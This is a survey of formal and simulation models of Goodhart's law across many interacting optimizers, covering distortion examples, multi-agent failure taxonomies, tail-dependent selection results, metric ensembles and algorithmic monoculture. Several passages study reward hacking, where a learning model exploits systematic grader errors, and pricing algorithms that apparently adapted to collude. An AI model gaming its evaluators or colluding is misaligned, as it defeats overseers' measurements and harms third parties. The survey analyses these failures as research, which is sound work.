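# Formal and simulation models of Goodhart effects among many interacting optimizers

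## Metrics, goals and the comparison between one strong and many weak optimizers

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or systems optimize for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that any pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, an education ministry wants pupils to learn but cannot observe learning directly, so it judges schools by test scores. When the scores have no consequences, pupils who know more tend to score higher. Once teachers' careers depend on the scores, teachers spend some lesson time on exam technique, and scores rise by more than learning does.

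An optimizer here is anything that pushes a metric up, whether a person, an institution, an AI system or a process without intentions, such as natural selection. Much of the theory covers only one optimizer, such as an education ministry or a single AI system in training. But a real school system has thousands of schools, each pushing up its own scores only moderately, and what one school does can change what its neighbours gain. Researchers have built mathematical models and simulations of such groups that bear on whether many weak optimizers distort outcomes as much as one strong optimizer would, a question the single-optimizer theory leaves open.

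### Goal, proxy and proxy error

G is the goal, what someone wants, and M is the metric or proxy, the measured quantity that the optimizer increases instead. Both assign a number to every possible state of affairs. The proxy error, M − G, is the part of the metric that does not reflect the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the same letters for AI training, where M is the training objective and G is how well the trained model does what its developer intended.

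Subtracting G from M only makes sense if they share a scale. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that a large error can be harmless. If a test gives every pupil ten points too many, M − G is ten for everyone, but the ranking stays the same, and a school that picks the top scorers still picks the right pupils. Error causes problems when it differs between options, especially when it is large where M is high.

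### How a single optimizer goes wrong

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects. In their basic set-up, a regulator sees the metric M but not the goal G, and admits only the states in which M reaches some threshold.

Regressional failure comes from noise and affects every inexact metric. If M equals G plus a random error, the options with the highest M tend to have both a high G and a positive error. Suppose that G and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A pupil who scores 20 points above the average is then, in expectation, only 10 points above it in learning. Picking the top scorer is still the best choice available, but that pupil will on average have learned less than the score suggests.

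In extremal failure, the optimizer pushes M into a range where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. This can happen because someone fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, or because the world works differently at the extreme. One example in the paper is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's range. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this mechanism as especially worrying because weak optimization may give no sign of the failure before strong optimization causes it.

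Causal failure requires an optimizer to intervene, not just choose among existing options. Rain and umbrellas are correlated, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Similarly, a teacher who alters the marks raises M without changing how much students have learned. This failure can occur even when the optimizer understands the system. A planner can understand wind perfectly, and a large enough group of windmills will still change the wind speeds that made the site attractive.

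In adversarial failure, another agent with its own goals responds to the regulator's choice of metric. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical, the colonial administration in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Although this example involves two parties, the account still concerns only one regulator and its goal.

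Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the regressional mechanism tends to appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial mechanisms. If this is right, a weak optimizer acting alone should mostly encounter the earlier, milder mechanisms. The worry about many weak optimizers is that their combined effect might amount to strong optimization.

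### How hard a metric is pushed

A convenient unit for judging whether pushes add up is the share of options that an optimizer rejects to reach the one it chooses. Rejecting the worse half of a pool, and then the worse half of what remains, leaves about one option in 1,024 after ten rounds. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts each halving as one bit, so an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities represents ten bits of optimization. Maier and colleagues likewise model stronger pressure as keeping a smaller top share. In best-of-n selection, a closely related model, the optimizer draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest M.

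The more options an optimizer rejects, the more error can concentrate in those that remain. Demski and Garrabrant bound this effect for quantilization, a procedure that picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted pool. If the average error over the whole pool is at most c, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error is in that fraction. Halving the pool once therefore allows an expected overestimate of up to 2c, and halving it ten times allows up to 1,024c.

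That is an upper bound, and the actual damage can be far smaller. Wahi gives an example in which a larger shift in the output distribution produces less error than a smaller one. Three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the metric wrongly awards one point to the second, so the average proxy error is 1/3. Raising the first output's probability to 70 percent cuts the error to 0.15, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.280. A shift of only 0.013 towards the second output raises the error to 0.40. Maier and colleagues stress that the behaviour of errors in the extremes of their distribution also matters. *How to measure optimisation power*, a short online post, points out that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is.

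### Distortion, with numbers

Distortion is how much less of the goal an optimizer achieves than it would if it aimed the same effort or selection at the goal itself. It can occur even when results on the goal improve. A school that drills for the test may still teach more than it did before, and the distortion is the additional learning that the same effort could have produced.

Another example from Wahi is small enough to work through exactly. A system produces one of five outputs, and there are two alternative metrics, A and B.

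| Output | How often it occurs | Goal G | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Metric A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while metric B overrates the most common output, a, which is worthless. Without selection, the average G is about 0.31. An optimizer that keeps the output scoring highest on metric A out of eight draws raises G to 0.68. Selecting on G directly would give 0.80, so the distortion is 0.12. With 1,024 draws, the optimizer almost always finds and keeps e, and G falls to 0.10 when 0.90 was available.

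A crowd of judges can replace this optimizer. Each judge sees two outputs and keeps the one with the higher score. This halves the options once, which is about as weak as optimization gets. In a knockout tournament of 1,024 outputs, 1,023 such judges produce one winner after ten rounds. The results below follow from Wahi's numbers.

| Arrangement | G achieved | G if aimed at the goal | Distortion |
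|---|---|---|---|
| One optimizer, best of 1,024 by metric A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,023 separate judges, each with its own pair, metric A | 0.48 on average | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Knockout of 1,023 judges, all using metric A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Knockout, five rounds by metric A, then five by B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Knockout, five rounds by metric B, then five by A | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Every judge in this table does the same modest thing. The distortion runs from nothing to total loss.

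### What a fair comparison has to fix

We can say whether many weak optimizers are equivalent to one strong one only after we specify the total optimization pressure, whether the optimizers use the same proxy, and how they are coupled.

Whether the separate judges and the strong optimizer are a fair match depends on whether total pressure is measured by effort or in bits. The separate judges in the table examine 2,046 outputs between them, twice as many as the strong optimizer, but no output survives more than one halving, or one bit. In the knockout the halvings accumulate, and the winner survives ten. Either measure can be defended, but a comparison that doesn't state which one it uses is hard to interpret. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) separates the evaluator from how aggressively a system searches against it, so two systems with the same evaluator but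 different pressure count as different cases.

Total optimization pressure can also change when optimizers interact. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a researcher who makes K attempts at a benchmark and reports only the best. Competition raises K, and so does AI that makes each attempt easier. In such cases, interaction makes each optimizer push harder, and a model that fixes K in advance leaves out this effect.

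The choice of proxy determines whether errors accumulate. When all the judges use metric A, the knockout is identical to the single strong optimizer, because the output that wins every round is the one with the highest A score overall. With two metrics this equivalence no longer holds, and in this example the order matters too. If judges use A first, they eliminate the worthless output a, and B then ranks the rest correctly. If they use B first, a takes every remaining place and the later judges have nothing else to choose from. The example is constructed to make the contrast stark, and errors in real metrics will seldom cancel or compound so cleanly.

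Coupling is any link by which one optimizer's action changes another's metric, data or payoff. Schools may be coupled because they compete for places in a league table, bid for the same few good teachers, or enter students for an exam whose grade boundaries depend on everyone's results. In the knockout, the link is that one judge's winner becomes the next judge's option. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) classifies the failures that result when several parties, each with its own metric and goal, optimize without coordinating. These include some failures that the failing party could not have triggered alone.

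Coupling also complicates the choice of benchmark for measuring distortion. Parties that pursue their true goals can still harm one another, as fishing fleets do when each wants only fish. A model that compares the crowd's result with an ideal, coordinated plan wrongly attributes this harm to the metric. Under the definition of distortion, the correct comparison is with the same parties, with the same links and effort, pursuing G instead of M. The benchmark also depends on whose G is used, since the members of a crowd may share one goal or each have their own.

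### Two kinds of model

Game theory represents coupling by making each party's payoff depend on everyone's actions. Its usual solution is the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better on its own objective by changing only its own action. If party i chooses action aᵢ and the others choose a₋ᵢ, the condition is that Mᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Mᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) for every party i and every alternative a′. This condition involves only the metrics M, so G can take any value at equilibrium. A modeller can solve the game once with M as the payoff and once with G, and the difference in G between the two solutions is the distortion. This method is useful because it gives a formula for how distortion changes with the number of parties or the strength of the link between them.

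The drawback is that this approach assumes the parties reach an equilibrium, and some may never settle into one. Santa Fe Institute's *CSSS2016 ABM* (2016), a set of lecture slides, describes strategic equilibrium as a state in which agents fully consider each other's behaviour. It proposes having players learn their strategies over repeated play to check when the assumption is justified.

An agent-based simulation is a computer model that gives many agents simple rules and records what they produce together, without assuming that they reach an equilibrium. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, explain that such a model may arrive at a Nash equilibrium or keep changing indefinitely, because the modeler does not impose the aggregate outcome beforehand. Agents can differ from one another, know little and make mistakes.

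The best-known example shows why the method suits questions about weak pressures, although it doesn't involve metrics. In *Introduction to agent-based modeling*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) place 133 blue and 133 orange agents at random on a grid of 400 cells. An agent moves to a random empty cell if too few of its neighbours share its colour. When agents want at least 30 percent of their neighbours to share their colour, the average share of same-colour neighbours ends up at about 75 percent, and when they want 40 percent, it ends up at about 83 percent. No agent requires that much segregation, and the result would be hard to guess from the rule.

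Axtell and Farmer compare each simulation run to a sufficiency theorem, because it shows that particular starting conditions and rules are enough to produce a particular outcome. It doesn't show that other rules would fail to produce that outcome, or that the outcome would hold under different settings, so modellers repeat runs with different random numbers and parameters. Axtell and Farmer regard simulation as mostly a complement to conventional economic models. Izquierdo and colleagues find it particularly useful for testing assumptions that theorists make for mathematical convenience, such as an infinite population or agents who can calculate each strategy's payoff exactly.

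## How failures among several optimizers have been classified

A modeller of many interacting optimizers first has to decide what kind of interaction to represent. Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms offer limited help because they cover one regulator and the parties that respond to it. Manheim therefore published a separate list for groups in a journal in 2019. In this scheme, a multi-agent failure occurs when a party that can do well in some circumstances acts against its own interests because of what others do. Nobody has to intend harm, and the system as a whole can keep working while one party fails.

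All five modes arise because each party acts on a simplified model of the world that leaves out the other parties or treats them as background noise. Manheim uses poker to show why nobody can fully correct this. In two-player Texas Hold'em without betting, the cards can be dealt in about 2.8 trillion ways. Even a restricted form of betting raises the number of possible situations to around 10¹⁸, roughly as many as in a four-player game with no betting. A player must also infer from each bet what the opponent holds, while the opponent knows this and may bluff. A school or a trading firm has far more than one opponent, so its model of them will be crude.

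### Failures that need no opponent

*Accidental steering* occurs when several parties together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate, causing one of the single-optimizer failures. In one of Manheim's examples, two Amazon sellers used programs that set prices by a fixed linear rule, and the price of a biology book rose to over $23 million. Such a rule is harmless if the rival's price stays fixed. But if one program charges 1.3 times the rival's price and the other charges 0.9 times, for example, both prices grow by 17 percent every round. Manheim also gives two small models of accidental steering in which actions that are safe individually add up to exceed a threshold.

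*Coordination failure* occurs when parties clash although their goals are compatible. Here they fail to anticipate what the others want, or that the others will need the same things. Manheim illustrates it with a model of resource contention. A fixed resource R goes to the parties in proportion to their bids. Party i has funds fᵢ, bids cᵢ, and has sᵢ = fᵢ − cᵢ left to put its share to use. Its share is

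Rᵢ = R · cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

and every party's goal is the total value that all of them produce:

G = Σⱼ Uⱼ(sⱼ, Rⱼ).

Bidding only moves the resource between parties, while spending on its use creates value. If everyone halved their bids, the shares would stay the same and everyone would have more left to spend.

Manheim does not specify U, so the model yields no numbers. Suppose that R is 1, that the value a party produces is its spending times its share, and that two parties have 12 units of funds each. Suppose each judges itself by its own output, so that Mᵢ = sᵢRᵢ. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 4 units. They split the resource equally, as they would have with tiny bids, but produce 8 units of value instead of almost 12. With n such parties, each bids a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its funds, and the group loses the same fraction of the possible value. That fraction is a third for two parties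 and approaches a half as n grows.

The waste in this example comes from the metric. If both parties instead maximize the total, each does best by bidding about 41 percent of what the other bids, so the bids shrink to almost nothing. Parties with the same goal can still waste funds if they don't know they share it. A party that thinks its rival will squander the resource counts the rival's share as lost, so it bids just as if it cared only about its own output.

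Manheim's real-world example is research funding. Spending in every field may benefit everyone, but researchers with different priorities compete for a fixed pool of money, and the effort they put into grant applications can't go into research. Manheim thinks the result is sometimes a net loss. A less capable party can also harm its own goal by winning resources and using them badly.

### Failures caused by an opponent

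In the other modes on Manheim's list, someone exploits the victim's blind spots. In *adversarial optimization*, the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system, and the opponent picks the situations that this model handles worst. A harmless example is a chess program that learns which openings its opponent plays badly.

In one of Manheim's toy models of this mode, how much a weak optimizer can do depends on how a stronger one has already filtered the options. A first party wants G₁ but selects options by M₁ = G₁ + X, where X is noise with mean zero. A second party wants G₂ and selects by M₂ = G₂ · X. If X is independent of G₂, then M₂ and G₂ are uncorrelated across all options, and selecting on M₂ is useless. But the first party keeps the options with high M₁, and in those X tends to be positive. Among the remaining options, high M₂ goes with high G₂, so even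 weak selection by the second party moves the outcome toward higher G₂.

In *input spoofing and filtering*, an opponent gives the victim false evidence or hides true evidence, and the victim treats what it sees as a fair sample of the world. For example, a seller can spoof buyers with fake product reviews, or filter what they see by discouraging dissatisfied customers from posting.

In *goal co-option*, the opponent controls something the victim depends on, such as its reward function, output or stored data. The victim's model assumes these are sound. For instance, an opponent can make a classifier much less accurate by changing a limited number of its training labels.

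These last three modes matter less for comparing many weak optimizers with one strong one, since they usually involve one party deliberately targeting another. Accidental steering and coordination failure can arise when each party is doing something modest and reasonable.

Manheim calls the list conceptually complete but notes limits. Most of the examples involve two parties, or several parties that are each harmless. They leave out manipulation through intermediaries and by coordinated groups, and Manheim accepts that larger numbers of parties may produce more specific kinds of failure. The list also omits factors that make metric failures worse, as when a crime-prediction system sends more police to an area and then learns from the extra crime they record. When Manheim first circulated the list in 2018, it had mostly human examples and no formal models, and Manheim was unsure whether it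 was exhaustive or free of overlaps. The published version adds sketches of toy models, but Manheim notes that a game-theoretic treatment would need to specify the system and the interactions more fully.

### Sorting by what the parties want

Some failures among several parties involve no faulty metric. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures among AI systems by how far their objectives coincide and by whether we want the systems to cooperate.

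They use "miscoordination" for cases where parties with the same objective fail to achieve it. The parties must have identical preferences over outcomes, as teammates do, so two rivals who want the same prize don't qualify. To illustrate this, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as American drivers do. They trained another to move left, following Indian convention. Either rule works when all drivers follow it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

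Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome among parties with partly different objectives that could be made better for someone without making anyone else worse off. It includes wars and lawsuits as well as overfishing. A low-stakes example would be AI assistants that each reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later where to eat.

Collusion is cooperation that we don't want, usually because it harms a third party. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. It would not count as a failure under Manheim's definition, because the stations benefited. The two classifications differ in whose goals are used to define failure.

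They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures largely regardless of what the parties want:

- information asymmetries, where some parties know things that others don't
- network effects, where a small change in the members or links of a network changes how the whole group behaves
- selection pressures, where training or users' choices favour undesirable behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to one another create feedback loops
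- problems of commitment and trust, which prevent parties from making deals that would benefit them all
- emergent agency, where harmless components combine into something with new goals or abilities
- multi-agent security, meaning the new kinds of attack that groups of systems make possible.

The authors stress that this list is not exhaustive and that the factors overlap. They exclude problems that arise in much the same way with a single AI system, such as making it pursue the intended goal. They regard Manheim's paper as the most similar earlier work, but think over-optimization does not neatly capture every factor. For Goodhart effects, their factors are most useful as a list of the ways optimizers can be coupled.

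### The argument for a single mechanism

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that one mechanism underlies Goodhart effects everywhere, from school tests to mating displays. They call it proxy failure, meaning any divergence between proxy and goal, even a partial one. In their account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The regulator may be a government, a market, a brain circuit or a population of peahens choosing mates.

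Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that bypass the goal. A regulator hopes to encourage actions that serve both the proxy and the goal, but it rewards actions that raise only the proxy just as much, and these are often easier. Agents also have less reason to do useful things that nobody measures. In Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government paid one cent for each rat tail to reduce the rat population. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty.

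The agents don't need to plan anything, because the pressure to optimize can come from natural selection. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns must race to reach one. In 1920, Hartman observed 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret speed in this race as the mother's proxy for health. A weak infant that has put its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier one, so natural selection favours big forearms.

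They therefore argue that even if agents are passive and variation is random, the system will sooner or later find the most efficient way to raise the proxy, whatever this does to the goal. If so, having weak optimizers only delays the failure. But the argument doesn't establish how long the delay would be, and in practice all that matters may be whether it is long enough for a regulator to notice and change the metric.

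John and colleagues also accept that pressure doesn't always produce failure. Some proxies have such a direct causal link to the goal that agents can't fake them. Lower stakes reduce the pressure, and the economic models they review recommend weaker incentives where agents can distort the measure. The regulator may also be under selection. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, staff may cut calls short and lose sales. If this continues, the company may go bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to fix the metric. However, the threat of bankruptcy only keeps the department's targets in line with profit, which is an imperfect proxy for public welfare. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to persist longest in institutions that face little such selection.

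### How metrics and gaming drive each other

When agents learn to game a metric, regulators often respond by demanding higher scores or adding new criteria, which gives agents something new to game. John and colleagues call this cycle the proxy treadmill, a term they take from McCoy and Haig. They expect it to make metrics unstable, inflated and more elaborate over time.

Their most detailed case comes from pregnancy in primates. Mothers' bodies originally treated luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, mothers came to require more, and embryos now produce the mimic in huge quantities. Mutations to its structure also keep it in the mother's blood for longer. University admissions follow a similar pattern when grades inflate and extracurricular activities become an additional criterion.

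An uninformative metric can stay in use because each regulator's results also depend on what other regulators do. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation on its own. Other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. A university in this position may do best to keep awarding inflated grades even if it knows they have lost much of their meaning.

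Because this cycle may keep a system far from equilibrium, John and colleagues suspect that equilibrium analysis misses some of the most interesting behaviour. They offer no alternative model. They acknowledge that existing formal models are field-specific, and that it is unclear how these models relate to one another or what a model of the unified mechanism would look like. Their hypothesis that complexity makes failure more likely also still needs rigorous testing.

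### Objections and the authors' reply

The journal published the article with commentaries, some of which challenge its central ideas. Burns, a psychologist, compares proxies with the rules of thumb people use to make decisions, which also replace a hard question with an easier one but don't usually get worse with use. Burns suggests that proxies fail when a regulator uses them to impose its goals on agents who want something else, in which case the remedy is to align the goals rather than look for a better proxy. This explanation fits the Hanoi case, where residents wanted the income more than they wanted fewer rats. It fits the opossum case less well, because selection can distort a proxy even when the agents have no goals to align.

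The philosophers Browning and Veit doubt that the treadmill is inevitable. In animal welfare science, early reliance on stress measures led researchers to overlook positive experiences. Browning and Veit think that a few carefully chosen measures, each covering a different aspect of welfare, could produce a stable result. This is plausible where the measures have different weaknesses, but Browning and Veit offer no model showing how many would be enough.

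Fernández-Dols, also a psychologist, rejects the division into success and failure. He argues that goals such as good education have many meanings, so no single measure can capture them, and whether a proxy "succeeds" depends on a society's willingness to believe in it. This objection also applies to the formal models, because distortion has no definite size unless someone specifies G. Bartlett similarly complains that the article gives no objective way to identify the goal of a system that nobody designed.

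Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) conclude in their response, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, that the commentaries confirmed their main proposition, and they propose a new interdisciplinary field called "proxynomics". Researchers in a range of disciplines recognized the pattern, which supports the view that it is widespread. This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because different causes can produce similar patterns.

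### What a classification can settle

A modeller can use a classification to decide what to include and to see that two failures need different remedies, but not to predict how large a failure will be. In the resource-contention example, the same kind of coordination failure can cause very different losses. When output is spending times share, two parties lose a third of the possible value. If output is instead spending times the tenth root of share, a bigger share helps very little, so each party bids just under 5 percent of its funds and the loss is the same percentage of the possible value.

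The same gap affects advice about weak optimization. Manheim considers methods that limit how hard each system optimizes, such as quantilization, and expects them to help prevent accidental over-optimization but not systemic failures caused by interaction. The original resource example shows that this expectation is too broad. If a rule stops either party from bidding more than 1 unit, both bid 1, and together they produce 11 units of value instead of 8. Lower bids help here because waste grows steadily with the bids. If a system instead collapses once total pressure passes a threshold, the same limit on each party may not prevent collapse when there are enough parties.

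## Whether errors in many different metrics cancel

Capping each party's effort is one way to limit the damage that many optimizers do together. A cap may be unnecessary if the optimizers use different metrics, because errors that differ between metrics partly cancel when the metrics are combined. How much this helps depends on how selection affects error, and the clearest results on that concern a single optimizer.

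### One metric under harder selection

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a metric M as the goal G plus an error that is independent of G. The optimizer keeps only the top share of options by M. As that share shrinks, the effect on G depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer (the tail of the error's distribution).

If one option is slightly better than another, it needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. When errors are normally distributed, large ones become rare so quickly that this advantage grows with the threshold, and harder selection keeps raising G. When errors follow an exponential distribution, the advantage is the same at every threshold, so G rises at first and then levels off. Under a power law, where very large errors are uncommon but never negligible, the advantage shrinks as the threshold rises,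 and options reach the highest scores through very large errors, almost regardless of their G.

In one of the paper's examples, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is small but follows a power law. As selection tightens, the mean G of the options kept rises at first, then falls back to about 0.5, the average without any selection. A high correlation between M and G gives little protection here. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a correlation of 0.9 across the whole pool justifies selecting the top 49 percent, but no smaller share. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

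The metric works better when G itself has a thick tail. If G's tail is thicker than the error's, the metric remains excellent under strong selection. In one case where the error had the thicker tail, harm appeared only when the optimizer kept about one option in four million (22 bits of optimization), which a weak optimizer would never do alone.

If the error is independent of G, a better option is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so selecting on M cannot do worse on average than picking at random. When the error depends on G, there is no such guarantee. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the thickest-tailed errors, and G falls without limit. They also simulate a recommender system whose suggestions gradually change what its user wants. The metric underestimates this change but still has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal.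 The best of 100,000 candidate algorithms scores 56,539 on the goal, while the one ranked highest by the metric scores 986.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases of dependence. In the first, G and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the mean G is about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

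They assume that G varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. G then keeps rising, although the correlation between M and G among the remaining options tends to zero. They call this outcome benign. Without the assumption, selecting for M can lower G even though neither distribution has a thick tail. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25.

In the second case, the options with the lowest G tend to have the largest errors, and the errors follow a power law. Harder selection drives G towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. The rule that thin tails are safer therefore does not hold for every kind of dependence.

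A flawed proxy can still be useful to an optimizer of limited ability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer who gives an AI agent a limited number of bits of information about the goal, and an agent that looks for the behaviour that scores best on the resulting proxy. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information. But they also prove that for any amount above zero, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure does better than acting with no information. They call this Goldilocks' law.

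The catastrophe result assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, or at best identical within known clusters, so the agent can learn little about one outcome from another. Goldilocks' law shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because it depends on the tail of the error M − G and nobody can write G down. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several metrics as a next step. This reduces the error itself, so it doesn't require knowing the breaking point.

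### The average of several metrics

Suppose that k parties each contribute a metric of the same goal, Mᵢ = G + eᵢ, and that selection uses the plain average of the k metrics. Each party then has only a small influence on the choice. Let every error have variance s², and let every pair of errors have correlation r. The sum of the errors has variance ks² + k(k − 1)rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

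s² · (r + (1 − r)/k).

Adding parties shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the variance never falls below s²r. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same fact as an effective number of independent judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the effective number stays below two however many judges are added.

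As an illustration, let G and all the errors be standard normal, and let selection keep the best 1 in 1,024 options.

| Metric used for selection | Variance of the error | Mean G of the options kept | Share of what perfect aim achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| G itself (perfect aim) | 0 | 3.37 | 100% |
| One metric | 1 | 2.39 | 71% |
| Average of ten, independent errors | 0.10 | 3.22 | 95% |
| Average of ten, r = 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.71 | 80% |
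| Average of ten, identical errors | 1 | 2.39 | 71% |

Going from ten metrics whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 to infinitely many would raise the mean G only from 2.71 to 2.75. Stronger selection increases the distortion in points of G. In this model, though, the percentage lost (last column) depends only on the error that remains after averaging, so it is the same whether selection keeps one option in ten or one in a million.

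When errors follow a power law, averaging the metrics delays the problem but does not remove it. A tenth of an enormous error is still large, so one badly wrong metric out of ten can give an option the highest average. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls as x^−2.5. The average of ten independent errors then exceeds a given high level about one thirtieth as often as a single error does. But the average's tail has the same shape, so strong enough selection will still pick options with large average errors.

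The formula also assumes a fixed set of options, but an optimizer that learns can look for new ones on which many metrics are wrong at once. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders in AI training, points out that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Averaging therefore works best on errors that a learning optimizer could not have exploited reliably anyway. The formula also leaves out cases where a single agent divides its effort among several metrics, or where parties pass their errors on to one another.

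### Why ten halvings are not ten bits

Parties often screen options one after another instead of averaging their metrics. Suppose that each of ten parties applies one bit of pressure by rejecting the lower half of the original pool on its own metric. More options survive all ten screens than the 1 in 1,024 that would survive if the screens were independent. Metrics of the same goal are correlated even when their errors are independent, because they all contain G. An option that passes the first screen probably has a high G, and so probably passes the second.

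With the standard normal numbers used above and independent errors, the ten screens together keep about 9 percent of the pool. An option passes every screen if G + eᵢ is above zero for all ten metrics, which means that G is larger than each of the ten values −eᵢ. G and these values are eleven independent draws from the same distribution, so G is the largest with probability 1/11. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the screens keep about 20 percent. If the errors are identical, they keep half, because the screens after the first remove no more options.

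So ten parties that each apply one bit apply about 3.5 bits together in the first case, 2.3 in the second and 1 in the third, all much less than the ten bits their separate efforts add up to. With independent errors, the mean G of the survivors is 1.59, compared with 3.22 when all ten bits are applied to the average of the same ten metrics, keeping 1 in 1,024.

If each party instead rejects the lower half of the options that reach it, as the judges in the knockout tournament did, exactly 1 in 1,024 remains. This happens only because later parties raise their cut-offs as the options improve. Whether a crowd's pressure accumulates therefore depends partly on whether its members apply fixed or relative standards.

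### When everyone picks the same metric

Parties often choose their own metrics, and they may all choose the same one because it is the most accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can lead to worse outcomes. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

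They prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm does best to adopt regardless of the other's choice, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one is better, on average, than the runner-up in the same ranking. The firm that hires second then gains from using a separate ranking instead of the first firm's. The second condition is that the second firm does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are left.

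A firm that adopts the algorithm ignores the harm it does to its rival by making competition stiffer. If the algorithm is only slightly better than the human evaluators, the firms' gains from adopting it are too small to make up for this harm, even without an external shock or unusual failure.

The theorem does not give the size of the loss, but a small example illustrates it. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0, and that each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's relative probability by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.5, a human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time. With a factor of 0.46, the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Both firms adopt it, and the expected total value of their two hires falls from 2.483 to 2.472, about half a percent. The shared ranking becomes better than separate human evaluations once the algorithm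 puts the best candidate first more than about 61 percent of the time.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on welfare loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice. It similarly concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market, but leaves other models of monoculture open. Monoculture can matter more to individual applicants, because one shared error can lead every firm to reject the same person.

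### How similar the errors of language models are

Using different algorithms offers little protection if they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent expected if wrong answers were random. In the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it happened 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent.

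Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared features. This is some evidence against the idea that collections of models will become more diverse as models improve. It is not conclusive, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two models could choose the same one independently.

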